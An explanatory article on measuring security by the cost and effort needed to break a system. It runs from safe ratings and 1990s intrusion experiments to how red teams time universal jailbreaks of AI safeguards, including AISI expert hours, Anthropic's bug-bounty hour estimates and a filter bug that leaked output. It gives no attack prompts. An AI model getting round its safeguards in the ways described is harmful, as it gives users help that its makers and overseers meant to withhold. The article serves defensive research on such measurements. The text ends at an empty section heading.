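# Measuring security by the cost of finding a failure

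## What does it mean to measure security by the cost to break it?

The cost to break a system is the lowest expected cost, to anyone, of finding and using a flaw in it. It is one of two common ways to describe how secure a system is; the other is to list its known flaws. Safe makers and cryptographers have long reasoned about cost. Researchers have recently applied the same reasoning to AI systems by asking how much time or money a person must spend to get a chatbot to give help that its makers meant it to withhold. They usually state the cost in hours, dollars or computation.

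A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. If a house has a window with a broken latch, the window is the vulnerability, and the exploit is a ladder and knowing how to lift the sash. Owners who want to learn about flaws before criminals do can hire a red team, which is a group of people or programs that attack a system on behalf of its defenders. They can also offer a bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw.

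Discussing the security of AI systems requires a few more terms, because the feared failure is often that the system gives a user harmful help, which involves no break-in. A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI system from giving such help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that makes the system do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a subject area, such as biological weapons, so someone who has one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each question.

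Researchers use different thresholds for "most". *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026), which compared the safeguards on four leading models, counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of filters for AI models, required detailed answers to all eight target questions, and an answer counted only if it earned at least half the score of a model without safeguards. An attack that worked on seven of the eight would therefore meet a three-quarters threshold but not this one. This makes the price of a universal jailbreak hard to interpret without knowing which threshold was used.

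### The definition

The wording of the definition comes from Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), he called the cost to break a system the "lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in it. Buyers of packaged software could not tell a secure product from an insecure one, so makers earned nothing by investing in security. Schechter wanted to give buyers a number they understood, which he thought would change that. He credited cryptographers with already using the measure.

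The word "anyone" makes the cheapest attacker the one who matters. If a system would cost most people a year of work and one specialist an afternoon, its cost to break is the specialist's afternoon. "Expected" averages out luck, since the same attacker might stumble on a flaw in the first hour or miss it for a month. And the cost covers finding the flaw as well as using it. Bennet Yee had already divided that work into parts: Yee (2001), in *Security Metrology and the Monty Hall Problem*, counted D hours to discover a vulnerability, E hours to engineer an attack on it and X hours to run the attack. Put together, the two papers give

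cost to break = the smallest value, over all possible attackers, of the average of D + E + X.

The total cost can fall suddenly if somebody publishes a working attack tool. D and E then drop to almost nothing for everyone else, and even an unskilled attacker pays only X. Measuring the cost can also lower it because, as Yee pointed out, the next team can learn which parts of the search to skip just from hearing that a flaw exists and how many hours it took to find.

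Nobody can compute the minimum cost of breaking a system directly, because every possible attacker would have to try. Schechter proposed estimating it by offering rewards for flaws. Most of the other methods come from older trades.

### Three older practices

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder mention the work factor, a principle used by analysts of physical security. It is the cost of getting round a protection, which the designer compares with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, for which there are 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. A person typing one guess every five seconds without a break would need about 26 days to try them all, and half that on average to find the right one. The password is therefore a fair barrier to someone guessing by hand, but a computer that tries a million passwords a second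 would get through all of them in under half a second.

Saltzer and Schroeder then explained why they thought the principle fitted computers badly. Many protections have no list of keys to run through, so an attacker cannot defeat them by systematic trial. He has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a programmer's mistake. They judged that it is very hard to estimate reliably how long such a search takes. Their objection is half a century old and still applies to every cost figure for software and AI.

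It has much less force against ciphers. An attacker without the key can always try keys, and cryptographers can count the steps in that attack and in any cleverer one they know, then price those steps on the cheapest current equipment. Schechter's example was that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, provided the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Yee described how cryptographers express the attacker's work as a function of quantities such as key length, and choose those quantities so that the work costs more than the attacker stands to gain. Some can prove that any efficient way to break the cipher would also solve a simpler problem, so they can work out the cost of breaking the cipher from the cost of solving that problem. However, the formulas give only the number of computing steps, and converting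 steps into money requires guessing future prices.

Safe makers have no formula for security and run trials instead. Blaze (2004) writes in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* that no safe is impenetrable, and that safes differ in how long they should take to open, what resources this requires and what evidence it leaves. The American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL) rates safes on this basis. Its standard for burglary-resistant safes (UL, 2009) listed classes from TL-15, for a safe whose door and front face resist tools, up to TXTL-60X6, for one whose door and body resist tools, torches and explosives. The numbers 15 and 60 are minutes. According to the manufacturer American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled testers attack the TL-15 door, and the safe fails if they open it or cut a hole of six square inches. The clock runs only while a tool is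 working. The retailer Safe and Vault Store adds that the testers have the blueprints and may take the safe apart beforehand.

Blaze admitted that fifteen minutes sounds weak, but the test conditions favour the attacker so heavily that a US government container rated at zero minutes against force may take an hour or longer to open in the field. He also warned against reading a rating as a strict lower bound on the time an attacker needs, because a tool that nobody had at the time of testing could cut that time sharply.

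Software can be tested like a safe, by hiring skilled people, giving them generous access, and timing how long they take to break in. Steel behaves in well-understood ways, so if drilling into a safe takes twenty minutes, drilling into another of the same model will take about as long. But the time it takes to find a programmer's mistake is much less predictable, and one person may need an hour where another, equally skilled, needs a month.

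### What a count of known flaws leaves out

Suppose two systems, A and B, each have zero known flaws. A novice spent five hours trying to break A, and a team of experts spent 500 hours on B. A count of findings would rate them equally secure. If the novice's time costs $30 an hour and an expert's costs $200, the failed search of A cost $150 and the failed search of B cost $100,000.

Suppose an expert typically takes 40 hours to find a certain flaw. The team that tested B had more than twelve times that long and would very probably have found such a flaw if B contained it, while the novice would almost certainly have missed it in A. The novice's failure therefore rules out little beyond flaws that anyone would notice at a glance. Neither record gives the cost to break the system, and A may be the stronger of the two. How much a failed search should change a reader's confidence depends on how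 likely the search was to find a flaw if one existed.

Suppose next that B's owner hires a better team, which finds three flaws in another hundred hours. B now has three known flaws and A has none, so a buyer who goes by the count picks A, the system that nobody has seriously examined. B's owner then repairs the three flaws. Yee asked what a fourth would cost to find but left the question open, because the cost of finding one flaw does not determine the cost of finding the next, and repairs change the system that the testers measured. He thought that only repeated rounds of red-teaming could show how the two costs relate.

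Something close to this happened in 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built as its hardest hacking trial. AISI planted no way in. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into the network in every attempt, so a count of successful break-ins would have been zero. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, then broke in on every run they completed. The weaknesses had been there all along, and the newer models were better at finding them. The result is limited evidence about real companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no human or AI team was responding to attacks, that AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections, and that an unintended fault in the network's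 router gave the models an easier start.

A count also fails in the opposite case, where every system has a flaw. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* disclosed that its testers had found universal jailbreaks for every AI system they tried. A yes-or-no record treats all those systems alike, but an expert broke one in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, while breaking another took more than seven hours and a newly invented jailbreak.

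Counting protective features measures security no better than counting flaws does. Schechter observed that when vendors compete on features such as strong encryption, rivals soon copy them, and adding new features takes time away from testing old ones. Oracle advertised its products as "unbreakable", and people then reported new vulnerabilities in them. Yee made a similar complaint about the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's influential 1985 scheme for rating computers. A machine could be rated as having strict access controls, for example, while a programming error still let an attacker bypass them.

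### Whose cost, of what failure, at what date

The cost to break a system depends on who is paying, what kind of failure they are paying for, and the date.

Schechter defines security by the cost to whoever can break the system most cheaply, but a test can only measure the attackers who take part. Lock ratings therefore depend on the attacker's skill. Blaze reports that a Group 1 safe lock should resist an expert for at least twenty hours, that a Group 2 lock is secure only against non-experts, and that most commercial safes have Group 2 locks. For AI, AISI expected that a novice would take far longer than the seven hours its experts took. FAR.AI's cost figures assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own automated toolkit. Breaking Grok 4.5 this way cost $58, whereas FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than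 $14,000. It called that result "not a certificate of safety" and added that, for some models, an expert's skill increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The red-teamers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier study of AI filters, were also only a subset of the people who might attack.

The cost of breaking a system also depends on what the attacker wants. A Class 5-V vault door, which the US government approves for its own use, is rated to resist one person's work for 20 hours if the entry must leave no trace, 30 minutes if only an inspection would reveal it, and 10 minutes if the attacker uses plain force. Yee argued that computers need at least three rankings, for secrecy, protection against tampering and staying available, because a public archive has no secrets to lose and an emergency ward cannot wait for its records. AI models also resist some attacks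 much longer than others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, put the time to get help with biological misuse at about five hours, against ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies had invested in protecting against a subset of requests. A model can therefore look robust in its developer's published safety document while users post its toxic replies soon after release.

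The date of a measurement matters because attackers and defenders both keep improving. The two AI systems that lasted ten minutes and seven hours against AISI's experts came out only six months apart, so defenders can raise the cost quickly. Attackers can lower it just as quickly. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168. Those figures are for someone who has the models with their safeguards disabled, as AISI did and the public does not. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on such threats, told organisations to regard any cyber-risk analysis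 from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

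## What happened when researchers timed attackers?

Reliability engineers can measure how dependable a machine is by running it and recording when it fails. In the early 1990s, a group of researchers at British universities asked whether the same statistics could describe a computer under attack. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) objected to the Orange Book much as Yee later did. They argued that nobody could tell from a system's grade how it would hold up under attack, or even be sure that it was safer than a lower-graded system.

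### Effort in place of time

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will run without failure for a given length of time. Littlewood and colleagues carried the definition over to security by matching its terms:

| Reliability | Security |
|---|---|
| Fault | Vulnerability |
| Failure | Breach |
| Conditions of use | Attackers, together with ordinary users |
| Time until the next failure | Effort until the next breach |

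The last row departs furthest from engineering practice. A faulty program can fail in ordinary use, but a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a deliberate breach, so its owner can't judge its resistance by how long it has run. Littlewood and colleagues therefore counted the attacker's effort, which includes her time, money, experience and ability, as well as the hours she spends practising on other machines.

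Nobody knows in advance how much effort the next breach will take, so they treated it as a random quantity, E. The security function

R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system withstands an attack on which somebody spends effort e. From this function a researcher can calculate the mean effort to the next breach. Schechter's cost to break is that mean for whichever attacker has the lowest one, stated in money. The researcher can also calculate the hazard rate, which is the chance, per unit of effort, that a breach comes now if none has come so far.

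The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate, λ, stays constant. Then R(e) = exp(−λe), and the mean effort is 1/λ. If the mean is 40 hours, the system has a 37 percent chance of surviving 40 hours of attack and a 14 percent chance of surviving 80. Under a constant rate, effort already spent doesn't change the expected remaining effort, so an attacker who has failed for 80 hours should still expect to need another 40.

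Software failures often come close to this pattern because the inputs that trigger them turn up more or less at random. Attackers choose their inputs, and Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons the rate might rise or fall. An attacker will try her most promising ideas first, so her chances per hour should fall as she uses them up. But she also learns from failure. Someone guessing among 10,000 equally likely passwords has one chance in 10,000 on her first try and, after 9,000 failures, one in 1,000 on the next. The two tendencies might roughly cancel and leave a constant rate, but the group had no data to check this.

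A long unsuccessful attack is more reassuring than the constant-rate formula implies if the rate is falling, and less reassuring if it is rising. Littlewood and colleagues also allowed for the possibility that some systems are never breached, however much effort goes into attacking them. In that case R(e) levels off above zero and the mean effort is infinite, even if every successful attacker needs only a day. Averaging the successful attackers' times would then badly underestimate the mean.

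### Where the analogy strains

Effort is hard to express as a single number. Littlewood and colleagues gave the example of a bribe, which takes an instant to hand over but whose chance of success depends on its size. An attacker who plants a flaw while a system is being built does nearly all of the work before there is a working system to attack.

Breaches also differ in how much they are worth to the attacker, and she can gain something without one. The password guesser who has failed 9,000 times has stolen nothing, but she could sell her list of wrong guesses to someone who would then need about 500 tries on average instead of 5,000. The owner may lose more or less than she gains, and he may not notice the breach.

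Reliability statistics also assume that the conditions of use stay fairly stable. Attackers abandon ideas that fail and invent ones that neither they nor the owner had thought of, so the mix of attacks keeps changing. Littlewood and colleagues suspected that this differs less from ordinary engineering than it seems to, since nature also produces inputs that designers failed to anticipate.

Adding up the effort of several attackers is also hard. If they are all alike, work independently and succeed at a constant rate, then a hundred people spending an hour each are as dangerous as one person spending a hundred hours. The group doubted this but had no better rule. They proposed experiments in which researchers would record "tame" attackers trying to break into a chosen system. They advised starting with modestly protected systems, because only those would be breached often enough to analyse.

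### Students against a working network

Brocklehurst and Littlewood then joined Tomas Olovsson and Erland Jonsson of Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg to run a pilot. They knew of no earlier experiment of this kind (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993, *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*). Their target was a network of 22 Sun workstations and a shared file server that other people were using for everyday work. They left it in the manufacturer's recommended configuration and planted no flaws.

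The attackers were final-year computer engineering students who worked with computers in their spare time. Each had an ordinary account and physical access to the workstations but not the server. Twenty-two people came to the briefing on 4 February 1993, and 13 of them filed at least one report. The rules forbade them to work together. The researchers set no deadline at first because they feared one would change how the students spread their effort. They announced one when activity tailed off, and the experiment ended after seven weeks.

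The students did most of the logging themselves. Before starting, each described their education, experience and any earlier break-ins. For every attack they filled in a three-part form covering what they expected to gain and spend, what they did and how long it took, and what came of it. They filled in another form for each breach. As a check, the network also logged more than 73,000 commands that they ran.

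The students sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. All nine students who tried the same well-known method on a workstation succeeded, and seven of them went on to take control of the whole system. About two thirds of the methods were standard ones, which relied on ready-made software or on weaknesses the students already seemed to know about.

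The researchers had worried that nobody would get in. The students managed plenty of breaches but kept poor records of the effort each one took. Some included planning time, while others counted only their time at the keyboard. Many filled in the forms late and probably guessed. The students also disagreed about what counted as one attack, so Olovsson and colleagues warned against reading much into the totals of 37 and 25.

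Better forms would have fixed only part of this. One program guessed seven passwords by running for about 24 hours on all 22 workstations. That is more than 500 machine-hours, but it probably took little of the student's own time. Other students downloaded tools that someone else had spent time writing. Olovsson and colleagues found no way to combine working hours, machine time, borrowed software and prior skill into one number. Red teams that report the hours they spent on an AI model face the same problem.

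Very few of the students tried anything more after one or two breaches, and some seemed disappointed that taking over the server had been so easy. A student who stops after the first breach provides one measurement of the effort needed to reach a breach, but none of the effort between breaches. Olovsson and colleagues concluded that the pilot had not produced enough data to determine the shape of the distribution.

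The researchers learned more about reward, but only qualitatively. The students valued control of the server far above control of a single workstation, and most said that interest motivated them more than the prize. They knew that they would not be penalized if detected and that they must not damage the system, so the fears and temptations of a real intruder had little influence on what they did.

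### Three phases

In *Towards operational measures of computer security* (1995), Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues described two later experiments on how to measure effort and reward. For *Security Evaluation of a PC Network based on Intrusion Experiments* (1995), undergraduates with little security expertise attacked a server that had personal computers connected to it. They were asked to make as many intrusions as possible, which gave them a reason to continue after the first.

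Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data of this kind to hypothesize that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, the attacker is finding her way around and has little chance of success. If she does get in, they write in a companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), it is more by luck than by intention. In the standard attack phase, she tries known methods and her chances are considerably higher. Once those run out, she enters the innovative phase, where she has to invent new methods and her chances drop again.

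Within the standard phase, the times between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution, and the breaches looked statistically alike. Jonsson and Olovsson took this to mean that the methods engineers use for failing components might also work for security, a question Littlewood and colleagues had left open. The answer is a partial yes, because the breach rate seems roughly constant in the middle of the process but rises and then falls over the process as a whole.

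Most of the effort of breaking a well-defended system probably falls outside the standard phase. The system's owner will have closed off the standard methods, so an attacker soon has to innovate, and the student data are thinnest there. In the pilot, Olovsson and colleagues saw students start from methods they already knew and almost never from ones entirely new to them. Anyone who applies a breach rate from the standard phase to a hardened system is likely to underestimate the effort needed to break it. The three phases are also a hypothesis that Jonsson and Olovsson drew from undergraduates at one university, and they claimed only that the data pointed that way.

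In *Formal Analysis of Security Metrics and Risk*, Krautsevich, Martinelli and Yautsiukhin later separated the fixed cost of an attack, such as the price of a necessary tool, from a changing cost, usually the attacker's time. They let the probability of success grow with the time spent, along either a log-normal or a Weibull curve. The hazard rate of a log-normal curve rises to a peak and then falls, so it suits the three phases better than a constant rate does. However, they chose these curves because engineers already use them for faults, and did not fit them to records of attacks. They also observed that the changing cost has no meaningful minimum, since a lucky attacker may guess a strong password in a couple of tries.

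### Brittle software and unvalidated measures

Measuring the attacker's work attracted people outside the universities. In 2000, Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood argued that the "adversary work factor" could be quantified. Bellevue University's *Is it time of Security Rating of Software and Systems* describes their paper as research for DARPA, the US defence research agency, and quotes their hypothesis that the measure gives "valuable insights into the relative strengths and weaknesses" of complex systems. The Bellevue post also calls for an independent body to give software a standard work-factor rating, much as Underwriters Laboratories rates safes.

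Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thought such ratings were out of reach. He debated the point with Andrew Jaquith in 2006 at MetriCon 1.0, a workshop on security metrics. According to the USENIX summary, Jaquith conceded that measurement without models would not be enough in the end, but he wanted people to start measuring something. Bellovin replied that software is too brittle to measure.

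Unlike a steel safe, a program may resist every attack until somebody finds one bug, after which it offers no resistance. Adding layers of defence helps less than one might expect, because the attacker can usually deal with them one at a time. Imagine a lock with three dials of ten positions each. If it opens only when all three dials are right, a thief may need 1,000 tries. If each dial clicks at the right position, he needs at most 30. Bellovin complained that layers of software behave like the clicking dials. The attacker's work grows with the sum of the layers instead of their product, and each layer adds little to begin with.

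He accepted that one could estimate the probability that a program contains a vulnerability, for instance from the effort reviewers have put into checking it. But he denied that anyone could state the program's strength.

This objection seriously weakens any claim that a program "takes 200 hours to break", which treats the 200 hours as a fixed property of the program. It does less to weaken the model of Littlewood and colleagues, who treat effort as random and so already allow for a breach in the first hour. They also expected that many further breaches through the same vulnerability could follow with little extra effort, so they applied their model only to the first breach through each one. Still, if a breach might take an hour or a year of effort, the mean is a poor guide to how much effort the next attacker will need. In the Chalmers pilot, everybody who tried one known weakness got in,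 much as Bellovin would have predicted.

Vilhelm Verendel surveyed 90 papers on quantifying security and found little solid evidence that the proposed measures represent operational security, that is, how well systems resist attack in actual use. To provide such evidence, a researcher would need to predict the effort required to breach a system and then compare the prediction with the effort real intruders put in, which they don't report. Littlewood and colleagues had already called collecting data from systems in operation "fraught with difficulty", and they turned to experiments with recruited attackers instead. But it is unclear whether students who risk nothing put in effort the way criminals do.

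### What timed experiments can settle

Timed attacks are most reliable for comparing systems. If the same people attack two systems under the same rules and fill in the same forms, mistakes in their time sheets affect both results in much the same way, so a large gap between the results probably reflects a real difference. Olovsson and colleagues suggested attacking several differently configured systems for this reason, and hoped to learn why some were easier to breach than others.

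A single success also sets a rough upper limit on the cost to break. If one student took over the server in an afternoon, the cheapest attacker needs no more than about an afternoon, unless the student was lucky. Failures by the thirteen students could not set a lower limit, however many there were, because someone else might know something they did not.

Experiments can also show how much a system's owner misses. The administrator at Chalmers knew that the experiment was under way but noticed almost none of it. He shut the system down a few times when it became overloaded, and his only definite response to an attacker was to restore a master password that a student had changed. He would have had little idea from his own records of those seven weeks that seven students had taken control of his system.

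Yee's question about how much more the next flaw costs to find, once the owner has repaired the first ones, is harder to answer by timing attackers. Olovsson and colleagues saw that in the ideal experiment, they would repair each flaw as soon as an attacker found it and then send that attacker back to look for another. But a repair made for one student would change the system for all the others unless the students attacked one at a time, which the researchers judged impractical because it would take too much work.

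## How is human effort against AI safeguards counted?

People who test AI safeguards usually state their effort in hours, and like the researchers at Chalmers, they have to decide which hours to count. In one campaign against filters built by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, everyone who attacked the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total. The time reported for the only serious flaw found was 30 hours.

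### AISI's expert hours

AISI measures how long one of its own experts takes to find a universal jailbreak that makes a model comply at a high rate. In the comparison described earlier, this took ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. AISI aimed both attacks at biological misuse, which companies defend more heavily than most subjects, and the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. AISI attributes such gains to additional safety training, filters that monitor conversations as they happen, and companies' efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

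The second model therefore took about 40 times as much expert effort, but the two figures measure different work. The ten minutes leave out whatever time somebody else spent discovering the public weakness, while the seven hours include the time the expert spent inventing a new attack. In Yee's terms, the first figure is mostly X and the second also includes D and E. Nobody knows how long the first model would have lasted without the public weakness.

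The comparison is still a fair answer to Schechter's question, because the cheapest attacker can also use a public weakness. If somebody published the new jailbreak before the company fixed the weakness, the time needed to jailbreak the second model could also fall from seven hours to minutes.

The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on which company made it. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reported that some companies' latest models took his team about 30 minutes and others about five hours. The gap between his times for biological and other harmful requests showed that the subject of the request matters even more. Safeguards can also be uneven within one subject, and AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

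The effort needed also depends on attackers' access to the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run it on their own computer. Attackers can then remove its refusal training and switch off any separate filters with little effort, and the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded. AISI broke open-weight models about as quickly as poorly defended closed ones.

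A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break. AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack AI models, then compared each model's resistance with its score on a difficult science test. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. So a company can't assume that a more capable successor will take attackers as many hours to break as the previous model did. It has to pay for the defences again and time the attackers again.

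Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric". One problem is that his team keeps improving. If its experts became more skilled in the six months between the two tests, the seven hours understate how long the earlier team would have needed to break the second model's safeguards.

Expert hours can also leave out a lot of machine work. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, describes four AISI experts who used a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until its safeguards failed. Olovsson and colleagues had the same problem measuring the effort of a student who left a password-guessing program running.

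### Six hours for GPT-5.5

In spring 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for hacking ability and tested the safeguards meant to keep criminals from using it. AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks the model carried out as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

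Six hours is far longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for harmful subjects other than biology, so OpenAI may have extended its stronger defences to hacking. But neither account gives the number of people who did the work. Four experts working together for six hours, for example, would have spent 24 expert hours.

The figure also applies to safeguards that OpenAI updated after the test. A configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked, so the test doesn't show whether breaking the updated model would take longer than six hours.

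AISI's blog lists no later post whose title or summary gives a time to jailbreak. OpenAI has since described its testing in other units. Its safety report *GPT-5.6* says that OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't convert either measure into expert hours. A refusal rate also covers only the jailbreaks in OpenAI's test, and attackers can invent others.

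### How Anthropic arrived at 4,720 hours

Anthropic used a much larger and more varied group of attackers. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, its researchers ran a bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. They invited 405 people, mostly from about 800 applicants, whom an AI model had scored for effort, skill and ethics. They counted 183 as active, meaning that each had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the filters at least three times. Most of those invited had attacked AI models before, and some hunted bugs full time.

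The testers had to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in all. It also told them how the system was built. After a first submission, it usually told them which answers had passed and let them try once more.

The researchers estimated testers' hours from usage logs because nobody had recorded them for the whole campaign. They divided time into equal blocks and counted a tester as active in any block where she sent at least one query. Her estimated hours were the number of active blocks times the block length.

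The measured time depends heavily on the block length. Suppose a tester sends queries at 10:05, 10:10 and 10:50. With 20-minute blocks starting on the hour, she was active in two blocks, which count as 40 minutes. With five-minute blocks, she was active in three, which count as 15 minutes. Longer blocks include more of the time she spends thinking between queries, but also more time when she may not have been working.

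To choose the block length, the researchers surveyed active testers partway through the campaign and asked how many hours they had worked. They paid $50 for each reply and made clear that the payment did not depend on the hours claimed. Sixty-nine people answered. The researchers then picked the block length that made the total hours estimated from these people's logs closest to the total they had reported, and applied it to everyone. This gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours.

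The researchers put a 90 percent interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours around their estimate of the total hours. They found the interval by repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the survey replies and measuring how much the estimate varied. They tested this procedure by fitting it to 45 of the respondents and predicting the hours of the other 24. The resampling alone gave ranges that were much too narrow. To contain the true total nine times out of ten, the range had to run from the 0.05th percentile to the 99.95th, so the researchers used those percentiles for the final interval. Their phrase "over 3,000 hours" is based on the low end of that interval.

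The widened interval allows for errors in the model, but it can't correct a bias that all the respondents share. The researchers warned that the estimate is too high if people generally overstate how long they work. The testers who didn't answer the survey may also have worked at a different pace from those who did. Automated queries seem to have mattered less. Removing the ones that arrived too fast for a person to type changed the estimate by less than 150 hours.

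The testers sent in 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and nine did so for more than six questions. When the researchers required full detail, no single report met that standard on more than five questions, and the best tester met it on six across all her reports. Over 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and four on the hardest.

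One tester's report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced its success to a programming error that let up to 128 tokens, or fragments of text, through after the filter had already flagged an answer. They did not count it because they wanted to test the filter. But a criminal wouldn't care which part had failed, and by Schechter's definition, which covers any flaw in the system, the tester had broken the system Anthropic was running with far less than 4,720 hours of effort.

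Anthropic had also made the filter so strict that it refused about 44 percent of the ordinary traffic to the company's chatbot, too much for a commercial product. The 4,720 hours therefore don't show how well a less strict filter would resist attacks. Anthropic then tried a less strict version in a public prize challenge, and its successor study tested four more systems with paid testers.

### Queries in place of hours

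*Constitutional Classifiers++* set eight questions instead of ten and offered up to $35,000. Its researchers divided the number of flaws found by the number of queries sent to compare systems that had received very different amounts of attention. They called a flaw "high-risk" if one attack obtained answers to more than five of the eight questions, by the same half-detail standard.

| System | High-risk flaws | Queries | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Self-reported hours |
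|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 27, the average for four universal jailbreaks |
| One filter that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 100, for the one universal jailbreak |
| Cheap filter backed by a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 33, the average for high-risk flaws |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 30, for the one high-risk flaw |

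The hours in the last column aren't all comparable, because the first two rows give the time taken to find a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, and the other two give the time taken to find one that answered at least six.

The query rates are easier to compare, but the counts are small. If the production version were just as hard to break as the system in the row above it, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.7 flaws on average, and one or none almost half the time, so this evidence barely separates the two. There is stronger evidence that the newer designs are harder to break than the oldest one. Together the three newer systems had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate filters, and chance would produce a gap that large in their favour only about one time in twenty.

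Those odds assume that every query has the same independent chance of success. But a tester sends a long run of related queries and may succeed only at the end, so luck plays a larger part than the odds suggest. For the last two systems, the researchers also replaced four of the questions, raised the reward for universal jailbreaks and gave testers sample questions with the marking schemes. This help should have made flaws easier to find, so the newer systems may be somewhat better than their rates imply.

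For the production version, the researchers also estimated total effort from the logs, using five-minute blocks, and got 1,736 hours, or 114 queries an hour. A person can hardly write and read that many, so the testers probably scripted many of them. When attackers use scripts, neither queries nor hours are a neutral measure of effort. By query count, a tester who sends a thousand small variations seems to have worked far harder than one who thinks for a day and sends ten queries, though their effort is about equal when counted in hours.

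### Whose hours?

The 1,736 hours for the production version are the total for all the testers, so they measure the size of the search. Dividing the total by the number of flaws found gives this group's average effort per flaw. The testers found one high-risk flaw, so the average is also 1,736 hours. The person who found it spent 30 hours, which is 58 times less because it leaves out everyone who searched and failed. Littlewood and colleagues had reason to worry about that omission.

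Which figure is closer to the cost to break depends on whether the finder was lucky or skilled. If any of the testers might equally well have found the flaw, a new attacker should expect to spend something like the pooled figure, which comes to $347,200 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier for an expert. If the finder knew something the others didn't, she could probably break a similar system in about 30 hours again. Schechter's definition uses the cheapest attacker, so the cost would then be close to 30 hours of work, or $6,000. One discovery isn't enough to tell which is true, but Anthropic could learn more by asking the same person to attack the next version and seeing whether she succeeds again.

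Reusing a known jailbreak takes much less time than either. AISI's expert, for example, took ten minutes, including the time spent finding the public weakness. The jailbreak keeps working on a closed model until the company fixes the weakness, and on an open-weight model for as long as people keep copies of the model.

A company can therefore announce that thousands of hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak while a government laboratory reports breaking a similar system in an afternoon, and both can be right. Something like this seems to have happened with Anthropic's filters. Davies said his team had worked with Anthropic on the filters, finding and reporting a number of attacks and helping to fix them. In the bounty for the third system in the table, no tester found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions, but the researchers disclosed in a footnote that experts outside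 the bounty had found universal jailbreaks. Those experts needed "substantial effort and automated tools", but the footnote doesn't include the number of hours they spent.

A report of the hours spent finding a jailbreak should also state how useful the resulting answers are, because jailbreaks often make a model less capable. When Anthropic's researchers tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. An attacker who needs correct instructions may therefore have to keep searching after finding a jailbreak that gets answers of any quality. AISI tries to measure the time needed to find a jailbreak that yields answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But it cautions that its compliance scores don't show whether a novice could use the answers.

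### Skill and access

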